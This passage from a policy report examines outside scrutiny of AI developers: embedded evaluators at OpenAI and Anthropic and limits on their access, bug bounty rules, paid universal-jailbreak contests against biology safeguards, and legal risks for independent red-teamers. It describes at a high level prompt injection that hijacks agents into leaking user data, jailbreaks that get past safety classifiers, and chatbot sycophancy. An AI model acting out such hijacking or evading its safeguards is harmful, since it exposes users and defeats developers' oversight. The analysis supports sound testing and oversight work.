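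These projects are much bigger than the first pilots. If Apollo's six people work full time, they will spend about two person-years at OpenAI, compared with three person-weeks for METR's March pilot at Anthropic. METR can also set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. But an outsider assigned one subject can't easily follow a lead into another part of the company. METR found flaws in Anthropic's monitoring in March because monitoring was its assignment. An evaluator studying one training run might never learn of a serious problem in the previous run.

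Charnock and colleagues propose instead that evaluators start with the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They say the developer should grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the evaluator that reason. In the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which helps readers understand the gaps but doesn't fill them.

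The longer timescale at Anthropic also matters. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because models and safeguards change quickly and somebody has to check whether a promised repair worked. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalised its details. If it doesn't happen, nobody from Transluce will be at OpenAI to see whether the company acted on the first report.

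### The argument over "employee-like" access

Critics quickly judged the November terms against Altman's promise. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message each other about their work. Von Arx argued that talking to employees matters because it reveals what an outsider has failed to ask about.

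Even Apollo, one of the two, can't talk freely to everyone, because OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer with a technical explanation to offer may not mind this, but one who thinks a manager has hidden a bad result probably will.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors and its decision to act without being forced to, but concluded that the programme did not meet the commitment Altman had made in September. OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz found that plausible, but the Accord is a weaker promise than Altman's.

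OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who was first author on the 2024 white paper and now leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI has good reasons for some restrictions. Evaluators may see trade secrets or instructions for building weapons, and a first project is a sensible time to find out which controls work. Charnock and colleagues themselves suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them and keeping them away from unrelated operations. But the critics are right about the wording. Transluce, which agreed to the terms and has no obvious reason to play them down, says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

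The restrictions may also prevent a useful answer. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the project. Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Before the agreement, Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

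### Three dismissals and who may talk to evaluators

A dispute at OpenAI a few weeks before the November agreements raised the same problem for employees. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

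The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, although Korbak's job was to talk to METR. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They also worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. After OpenAI published the November terms, Korbak called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

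Both sides could be partly right. A company can authorise an employee to speak to an evaluator and still forbid them to share certain information. To decide between the two accounts, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policy in force when the researchers sent them, and any permission Korbak had received. The announcement that someone broke a rule on sensitive information doesn't show whether the rule was reasonable or clear. Korbak's job involved METR, but Korbak may still have told METR things that the job didn't cover.

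Whoever is right, other employees have learned that contact with an evaluator can end in dismissal. OpenAI's list of approved contacts may help a little, since people on it can prove they had permission to talk. It doesn't help an employee who has seen something worrying but isn't on the list. A developer that wants to let evaluators hear bad news should put in writing, before the work starts, what staff may tell evaluators, and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. It should also give staff a confidential way to raise safety concerns with the evaluator.

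### What evaluators can publish

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive information. Under the November agreements, OpenAI's assessors also write their own reports, and OpenAI can redact confidential information. This improves on the 2025 contracts, which required OpenAI's approval before publication.

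Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's statement that its terms let OpenAI request the removal of confidential material, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. A reader might therefore learn that Apollo considers a safeguard weak without seeing the test behind that conclusion, and would have to trust Apollo's judgement, though that is still better than having only OpenAI's.

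Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs, if its access covers them, or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a say in whether its employees' evidence becomes public.

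Transluce's restrictions are tighter in one respect. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about such models. OpenAI's main argument for embedding outsiders is that they can examine models during training and internal use, so the public will not see some of the evidence that embedding was supposed to provide. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

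OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before evaluators described them. A delay is reasonable for a jailbreak that still works, since a public description would help attackers first. It is harder to justify for a finding that a developer's tests are poor. OpenAI replaces its models so quickly that even a modest delay could mean a report appears after the model it covers has been replaced. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter, with only narrow redactions allowed and a note of any that matter to the conclusions.

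METR's recent work on Anthropic shows why private access is worth having even when much of the evidence stays secret. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was only just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not false, but only someone with access to both versions could have pointed out that it gave readers a less exact picture than Anthropic had.

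### When an evaluator and a developer disagree

None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a release. If the developer ignores an evaluator's warnings, the evaluator can only take them to someone with more power. Transluce must first raise disagreements over access or redactions with its OpenAI contact. It can then go to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and may approach the committee directly if that fails. This route is serious because the committee belongs to a board, not to the team under review.

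Charnock and colleagues go further, recommending that each developer make a named senior employee accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. The developer should then publish which recommendations it will adopt, how it will carry them out and, later, its progress. If a particularly serious problem remains after the board has considered it, the evaluator should be able to take it to a government body. Contracts would need to state this clearly, so that an evaluator does not have to guess in an emergency whether calling a regulator would be a breach. OpenAI's 2025 contracts allowed disclosure "required by law" but otherwise bound assessors to confidentiality.

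Payment can also compromise outside experts' independence. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors regardless of the result, and some decline. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and space. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thought its role looked much like contract work for OpenAI, but he also cited a report that it had turned down an acquisition offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests some independence.

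An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the developer, which can decline to invite it back. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and personal ties to Anthropic that would disqualify an accountant from auditing. On the last point, Gyges cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim that it audits anyone or provides meaningful oversight.

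These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its work still has value. The March pilot found real weaknesses, and the comparison of Anthropic's two reports gave the public a useful fact. The more basic problem with the comparison to bank supervisors is that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas an AI developer can end a voluntary arrangement unless a law requires it to continue. The evaluator's criticism therefore has to be strong enough to matter, but also mild enough, or popular enough with the public, that the developer keeps inviting it.

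### Responsibility with a partial view

An evaluator can fairly answer for the quality of its work within the access it had. If Transluce reviews a set of OpenAI's alignment tests and calls them sound, it is responsible for that judgement, but not for tests that OpenAI kept from it, provided it tells readers that such tests exist or that it could not find out whether they do. Similarly, if a red-teaming firm's contract covered only short conversations, the firm should say so in its report, and the developer that wrote the contract is responsible for the lack of testing on longer ones.

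This division works only if the outsider is free to describe the limits on its work. Under the 2025 contract terms, a developer could have announced that independent experts had tested a model, while the experts could not disclose how little they had seen. Apollo's right to explain its conditions publicly, which it used within weeks, may therefore be the most valuable part of its agreement. If the project ends without a definite finding, OpenAI should not be able to present that result as reassurance.

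The subjects these evaluators study further limit what they can answer for. OpenAI's first embedded assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and Charnock and colleagues also focus on risks from developers' internal use of AI. These risks are serious, but they differ from the danger facing the person using the companion app. Transluce comes closest to addressing that danger, as it will look at tests for manipulation. None of the four is assigned to find out what happens to a suicidal user after several hundred messages. OpenAI does consult a network of physicians and an expert council on well-being, but their advice is not an independent test with published results.

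Outsiders can change a product even without the power to stop it, as the DALL-E testers and SecureBio did when they found problems before release. They owe the developer an early, specific and clear warning, and they should take it to someone more senior if the first recipient does nothing. Once Transluce has delivered an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee, the committee's members can no longer claim they weren't told, and they should answer for what they do next.

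## Bug bounties and the harmful outputs they leave out

Contracted experts test what the developer asks them to test. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws, and it can also reach people the developer has never heard of. It pays them only if they find a flaw that the published rules cover.

### From scope to payment

The company first publishes a scope, which lists the products people may test and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. A researcher who finds such a flaw sends in a report with the steps that produced it, usually through a platform such as Bugcrowd or HackerOne. Staff try to reproduce the flaw, then triage the report, deciding whether it is valid, how serious it is and which team should handle it. If they accept it, the company pays the researcher and repairs the flaw, though not always in that order.

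Under the May 2026 rules for its public bounty, Anthropic requires a working demonstration, pays only the first person to report a flaw, and gives a single reward for several flaws with the same cause. In return, it promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue researchers who follow the rules in good faith. People testing outside a programme may lack that legal protection.

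This procedure suits ordinary software. If a flaw lets one customer read another's messages, staff can reproduce it, change the code and repeat the steps to check that the flaw is gone. It is less obvious how to apply the procedure to a chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice, and many companies don't try.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting policies of 264 companies that build AI products. About 40% offered rewards, while 36% had no public reporting channel. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports about it, but jailbreaks were in scope in only 3 of the 11 policies that mentioned them, harmful or insecure output in 10 of 22, and hallucination in 1 of 7.

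Piao and colleagues then looked at 320 incidents involving these companies from a public database. Most concerned content safety, where the companies' policies were least open to outside reports. One weakness of the comparison is that many of the incidents come from journalists and users, who are more likely to notice a shocking answer than a quiet data leak. Even so, outsiders have the least reason to look for some of the failures the public notices most.

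### OpenAI's rules since 2023

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty programme in April 2023. It excluded model safety issues because, OpenAI wrote in the rules, they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The exclusion covered jailbreaks, hallucinations, and getting the model to say bad things or explain how to do them. OpenAI would pay for a report of one of these issues only if the issue also had a verifiable effect on the security of an OpenAI service. Researchers could report other safety issues through a feedback form, without pay. By March 2026 the programme had rewarded 409 security vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

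That month OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't count as security flaws. It mainly covers the hijacking of agents, which are models that act for a user, for example by browsing websites or handling email. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page so that the agent reading it leaks the user's private information. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time. The programme also covers agents that carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways of evading account bans. Several of these categories protect OpenAI more directly than they protect its users.

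The 50% rule helps staff reproduce the attacks they receive, but it is a poor measure of danger. If an attack works 40% of the time and reaches 10,000 agents, it hijacks about 4,000 of them. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold far too high. It also quotes a softer rule: OpenAI may accept a less reliable attack if its effects are serious and the researcher can show that it wasn't a fluke. The 40% attack might therefore earn a reward, but a researcher deciding whether to spend a month looking for it couldn't count on being paid.

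General jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI's one concession is that it may pay, case by case, for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The remediation requirement carries over the 2023 objection. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes the company as saying that it wants to reward bug fixes and cannot reward "requests for general product improvements".

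The rewards for safety findings are also much smaller than those for security flaws. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives a maximum of $7,500. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI now pays up to $100,000 for exceptional critical security findings, or $172,000 with bonuses. When the Forum post appeared in 2026, the safety programme had rewarded six findings, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum. The post's likeliest explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but it also raises the possibility that few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI was keeping payments down. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects, so an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

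### Private prizes for biology jailbreaks

OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks. Since July 2025 it has run private contests for universal jailbreaks, which must work across a whole set of forbidden questions about biological (and at first also chemical) threats. The first was OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), followed by its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing programme and doubled the main prize.

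| Announced or opened | Model | Task for a single prompt | Main prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Get answers to ten questions | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Get answers to ten questions without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | Get answers to five questions without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Defeat OpenAI's set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

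In the first three rounds, the prompt had to work without any earlier messages to prepare the model. This makes entries easy to compare, but it also means the contests did not test long conversations like the one in the companion app.

OpenAI restricts who can enter its bounty. It invites people from a vetted list of biology red-teamers and considers applications from others, who must give their name, affiliation and experience. In September 2025 it also asked applicants for a 150-word plan. Everyone admitted signs a non-disclosure agreement. Until July 2026, only the first universal jailbreak earned the full prize, so any award to a second researcher who found a different one was at OpenAI's discretion.

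### Anthropic's classifier challenge

Anthropic divides its bounties similarly. Its public programme excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and asks people to report them by email. Its jailbreak contests are separate and mostly private. In August 2024, Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks against a safeguard it had not yet released.

That safeguard was a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, programs that check what the user types and what the model writes against a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive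 to run, so Anthropic reworked it.

In February 2025 the company let anyone attack a version of the system for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did after that. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. A second entry was borderline. Anthropic had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid $55,000 so that all four would get something. The other 335 participants received no money, and the total payout came to about $15 for each hour spent on the challenge.

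These results don't show that an open contest finds more than a private one, because the questions and probably the filters had changed. Anthropic also gave participants in the open contest an automatic grader that immediately told them whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. The company also left its filters unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have spotted repeated attacks and responded. The challenge did show that determined strangers could break the system in under a week, which two months of private testing of the prototype had not shown.

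The prizes have since grown. In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system. Under Anthropic's ongoing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted applicants can earn up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. They get free access to a copy of the latest model with its live filters, and the company alone decides how harmful the answers are.

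In July 2026 Anthropic also began taking reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, and published a draft scale that rates such jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how hard it is to discover.

### Google's rules

Google began rewarding reports about generative AI in October 2023. Brown and Jaycox (2024) write in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that the company received more than 140 such reports over the following year or so and paid out over $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, about the same rate as in Google's other bounties.

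In October 2025 Google gathered its rules into a single AI reward programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists what it covers, including attacks that alter a victim's account, leak private data or steal a model's parameters. The top listed reward is $20,000, for altering a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app, though TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* gives the maximum as $30,000. The programme pays nothing for jailbreaks or alignment problems. A prompt injection (hostile text that the model mistakes for instructions) does not qualify by itself, but it can if it changes somebody else's account.

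Google asks people to report dangerous content through the feedback buttons in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that the buttons record the model version and the user's context, which safety staff need to diagnose the answer. This is a good reason to use the buttons, but it doesn't explain why Google couldn't pay for the occasional report that leads to an important change.

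### Three reports put through the rules

Suppose a researcher has three findings. The first is a jailbreak that makes a chatbot reply rudely. The second is a chatbot telling a 15-year-old with signs of appendicitis to take a painkiller and wait until after the weekend. The third is a universal jailbreak that produces detailed answers about biological weapons. The published rules would treat them roughly as follows.

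| Report | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude reply | Refused, as an example OpenAI itself gives of what it won't reward | Unpaid, redirected to email | Unpaid, redirected to product feedback |
| Dangerous medical advice to a teenager | Probably unpaid and redirected to the feedback form, with a slim chance of a case-by-case reward | Unpaid, redirected to email | Unpaid, redirected to product feedback |
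| Universal biology jailbreak | $50,000 for a member of the private programme | Up to $35,000 for an accepted participant | Unpaid, redirected to product feedback |

Few people would object to bug bounties leaving out rude replies, since companies could spend their whole bounty budget on reports of insults without making anyone safer.

The medical advice is a harder case. It offers a direct path to user harm, which meets half of OpenAI's case-by-case test, but the researcher must also propose a discrete remedy, and "train the model to take stomach pain more seriously" sounds like a general product improvement. ITPro also reports that an attacker must be able to abuse the flaw, and the teenager is not an attacker. The researcher would have a better claim if they discovered that the protections for under-18s switched off whenever a user reopened an old chat, because an engineer could fix that.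 The reward would then depend on the cause of the bad answer, which an outsider often can't see, rather than on how badly the answer could hurt the teenager.

Even the biology jailbreak earns a reward only if the researcher already belongs to a private programme and tests a model that is in scope. Someone who finds the jailbreak by chance in the ordinary chatbot has to apply first. Since May 2025 Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal biology jailbreaks that people find on social media or other public forums, but it didn't offer a reward for them when it announced this. Google's AI reward programme would pay nothing for the finding, although the company said in 2024 that it planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks.

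### Are jailbreaks too indistinct to reward?

Brown and Jaycox give the most careful defence of leaving jailbreaks out of bug bounties. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who typed it, so its impact is hard to assess. Two jailbreaks may be variations on one idea, which makes it hard to decide who reported it first. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks, so blocking one may achieve little. Staff often can't reproduce a bad answer, because a model's responses can vary even when nothing has changed, and small changes in training or settings also alter them. If a failure occurs once in a hundred tries, staff need about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

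OpenAI and Anthropic have found ways round most of these difficulties in their biology programmes. They name the model, fix the questions and define success in advance. Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks, so somebody must judge whether two are the same, and its staff made similar judgements about the four successful entries in February 2025. OpenAI raised its prize to $50,000 without expecting to eliminate universal jailbreaks, so it evidently thinks one is worth buying even if there will always be more. From each one, the company learns how its defences fail and how much effort an attacker needs.

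The claim that jailbreaks are not discrete bugs is therefore mostly right about repair, since training a model to resist one attack may leave it open to the next. There are exceptions. OpenAI got rid of the sycophancy in its April 2025 update by restoring the previous version. But the claim doesn't justify refusing to pay for any jailbreaks, as the companies' own programmes show.

Google's point about a user's own session is weakest for ordinary harms, where the victim can be the user, like the teenager with appendicitis. The point comes from computer security, where the attacker and the victim are usually different people and an attacker who breaks only their own account does little damage.

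A better argument for excluding that teenager's case is that reports of bad medical advice are hard to grade. A grader can check an answer about a pathogen against a prepared list of details, but whether medical advice is dangerous depends on the user's age, symptoms and earlier messages. A company that paid for any bad medical answer would get thousands of staged conversations, many of them written by AI, and would need doctors to read them. Most would describe problems the company already knew about. Piao and colleagues found that companies commonly excluded AI flaws because they saw no demonstrable impact or regarded the output as expected behaviour, and many of these reports would fit those reasons.

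This argument counts against an unlimited offer, but not against a purpose-built contest. A developer could publish twenty medical situations involving teenagers, have doctors write the marking scheme, and pay for any ordinary way of asking that produces dangerous advice in, say, three conversations out of twenty. It would be paying for evidence of a pattern, as it does with biology jailbreaks. There is some precedent for rewarding reports of harms that can't be traced to a single faulty line of code. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws, mentions Twitter's 2021 bounty for bias in its image-cropping algorithm and another on bias against queer people.

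Some people are paid to find ordinary harms. OpenAI, for example, pays its own staff to test answers about self-harm. But there is no standing reward for outsiders who notice something the staff didn't think to test. A teacher who saw pupils getting the same dangerous advice about dieting could fill in a form but wouldn't be paid, while someone who tricked an AI shopping agent could earn thousands of dollars.

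Prizes from outside organizations don't yet fill this gap. The security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The contest rewards people for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies, with a new emphasis on agents. Skilled attackers can now earn money in several places, but there are still almost no rewards for attentive users who report harmful outputs they didn't set out to cause.

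### What participants may tell the public

The programmes that pay for the most dangerous outputs also have the strictest confidentiality terms. In OpenAI's biology contests, the non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to describe a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it, or to reveal the test questions, details of the filters or information about the model. Anthropic may keep and publish whatever participants submit.

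Companies are less restrictive about ordinary security flaws. Google asks for reasonable notice and time to make repairs, but doesn't otherwise try to control what researchers publish; Brown and Jaycox sum up the policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". Under its original bounty, OpenAI requires researchers to wait for permission to publish, which it aims to give within 90 days. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish under its public programme, but asks them to wait for written confirmation.

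Biology warrants more secrecy about methods, because attackers might adapt a published jailbreak even after the developer had fixed it. That risk doesn't justify hiding the fact that somebody succeeded. When OpenAI doubled its biology prize in July 2026, it didn't say in the announcement whether anyone had won the old one. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI raised the prize because its safeguards had held and it wanted stronger attacks, or because they had failed and it wanted to find the remaining weaknesses.

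Deployers have the same problem. Software companies routinely check the CVE list, a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, for flaws in products they depend on. OpenAI doesn't assign CVE entries to jailbreaks, hallucinations or ways around its content policies (OpenAI, 2025). The makers of the companion app could read every public security notice about the model they use and never learn that a bounty participant had found a way past its safeguards, or whether the developer had fixed them.

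Secrecy also leaves the developer to decide what counts as a success. When a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic may well have been right, but because the claim was public, other people could ask what it had examined. If Anthropic rejects a claim inside the private programme, the participant can't show the evidence to anyone else without its permission.

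Developers could publish much more without helping attackers, including how many people took part, how long they spent, how many succeeded, and how long each jailbreak worked before a fix. Three days after its 2025 challenge ended, Anthropic published the number of participants, their estimated hours and the number of winners. It named the winners the following week.

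## Researchers who test without an invitation

Some academics, journalists and hobbyists look for harmful outputs through ordinary accounts, without a contract or a place in a bounty programme. Because no developer chooses their subject and they have signed no non-disclosure agreement, they can study failures that a paid tester's assignment leaves out. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists some of what outside researchers had found in released models, including weaknesses in languages with little training data and ways to remove a model's safety training through the developer's own customisation service.

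These researchers have still agreed to the terms of service that came with their accounts, and those terms often forbid the tests they want to run.

### What the terms forbid

The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, with Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to all its users.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
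|---|---|---|
| Getting past safeguards | Users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" | Users may not jailbreak a model "without prior authorization from Anthropic" |
| Automation | Users may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" | Users may not automate the creation of accounts |
| Grounds for suspension | A breach, a legal requirement, or use that "could cause risk or harm" to anyone | A suspected breach |

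OpenAI had the same ban on bypassing safeguards in its 2025 terms for businesses. According to Longpre and colleagues, the terms of Google, Meta and several smaller developers also prohibited jailbreaks in 2024.

The bans are sensible because a jailbreak looks the same whether a researcher or a poisoner types it, and a developer wants the right to cut off the poisoner. But the bans also cover the researcher, which can be awkward. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, for example, has a form for submitting universal jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats, yet anyone who deliberately found one without Anthropic's authorisation has broken its usage policy. Anthropic probably wouldn't punish someone who used the form, but a researcher planning months of work would want that assurance in writing.

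A researcher can test for the hypothetical companion app's failure without a jailbreak, by writing like someone in despair and checking whether the chatbot still offers a crisis line after 300 messages. But a useful result would need many such conversations, so the researcher would want to run them with a script, which OpenAI's consumer terms prohibit. OpenAI allows scripts through its programming interface, but the model there may lack the consumer product's memory, system prompt and filters.

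In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) describe trying to test whether health chatbots change their advice to suit the user. They invented users with different locations, beliefs and social circumstances and wrote conversations for them, but terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted testing at scale. The team could not reliably reset a browser session to a clean state or find out which facts about a user affected the answers, and the models changed without version labels. Simple factual questions got stable answers, which hid sycophancy that emerged over longer conversations. The paper reports obstacles rather than rates of bad advice, so it doesn't measure how dangerous these chatbots are, but it does explain why so few outsiders can measure this.

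### Losing an account

The most likely penalty is account suspension. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, but in one public case, an artist who showed that Midjourney's system reproduced copyrighted images repeatedly lost access without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can cost hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is hard when the company has blocked the researcher's credit card and email address. Academics may also need the suspended account for unrelated work.

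This evidence comes from informal conversations among researchers, so it can't show how common suspensions are. Longpre and colleagues thought OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. They also heard only from people who had gone ahead with safety research, not from those who had given up on it. These researchers described choosing milder attacks than the ones that worried them, or sharing results only with close contacts. Many studied models such as Meta's Llama, which they could download and run without an account that a company could close. That is safer for the researchers, but it leaves the most widely used chatbots with less scrutiny.

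On 23 October 2026 a security researcher known as log4j reported that OpenAI had closed their account, which held about $500 of credit, for "cyber abuse". The researcher had been using OpenAI's tools to analyse the software in their own Samsung television, not testing a model. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) that OpenAI restored the account after 11 days and apologised for "incorrectly" deactivating it. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon had already explained that such blocks were mostly accidents, because the boundary is hard to draw. The case had caused a public argument by the time OpenAI restored the account, and a student with no following might have waited longer.

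Researchers who ask for permission first do not always get a reply. In November 2026, one team reported leaving some models untested because their developers had not responded to its requests.

### Computer-misuse and copyright law

Breaking a website's terms is generally a matter of contract, as Gorijavolu and colleagues note, but two American statutes could make it more serious. One, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows lawsuits and criminal charges against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. It is unclear whether a jailbreak does either. The researcher has a valid account and has only typed text into a field meant for it, but the developer has expressly forbidden such prompts. Longpre and colleagues call the analysis complex, and mention that OpenAI, in seeking to dismiss a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, alleged that the newspaper's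 research into its model amounted to hacking.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A developer might argue that its software is a copyrighted work and that its safeguards control access to it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how some researchers who studied online platforms and gathered data directly from users received legal threats.

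Since 2022, the US Department of Justice's policy has been that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the computer-fraud statute. The policy defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw or vulnerability, and a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm may not count as either. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance. The policy also binds only prosecutors, so a developer could still sue.

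Copyright law has an exemption for good-faith security research, and petitioners asked for another that would let researchers study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress, who rules on exemptions every three years, turned them down in October 2024. The Register of Copyrights had advised that many of the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms rather than from section 1201, so an exemption would not solve them. The refusal left unsettled whether jailbreaking is legal until at least the next round, due in 2027, and the Register's reasoning suggests that the more useful promises to researchers would have to come from the companies.

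### The 2024 proposal for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues drafted two such promises. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue or threaten anyone who did good-faith research within its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any of its terms that prohibited the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would state that the research was done in good faith.

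A promise not to sue does little to help a researcher who can't log in, so the technical safe harbour would commit the developer to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. The developer would also offer independent review of access requests, provide a transparent appeal, and restore any account it had closed by mistake.

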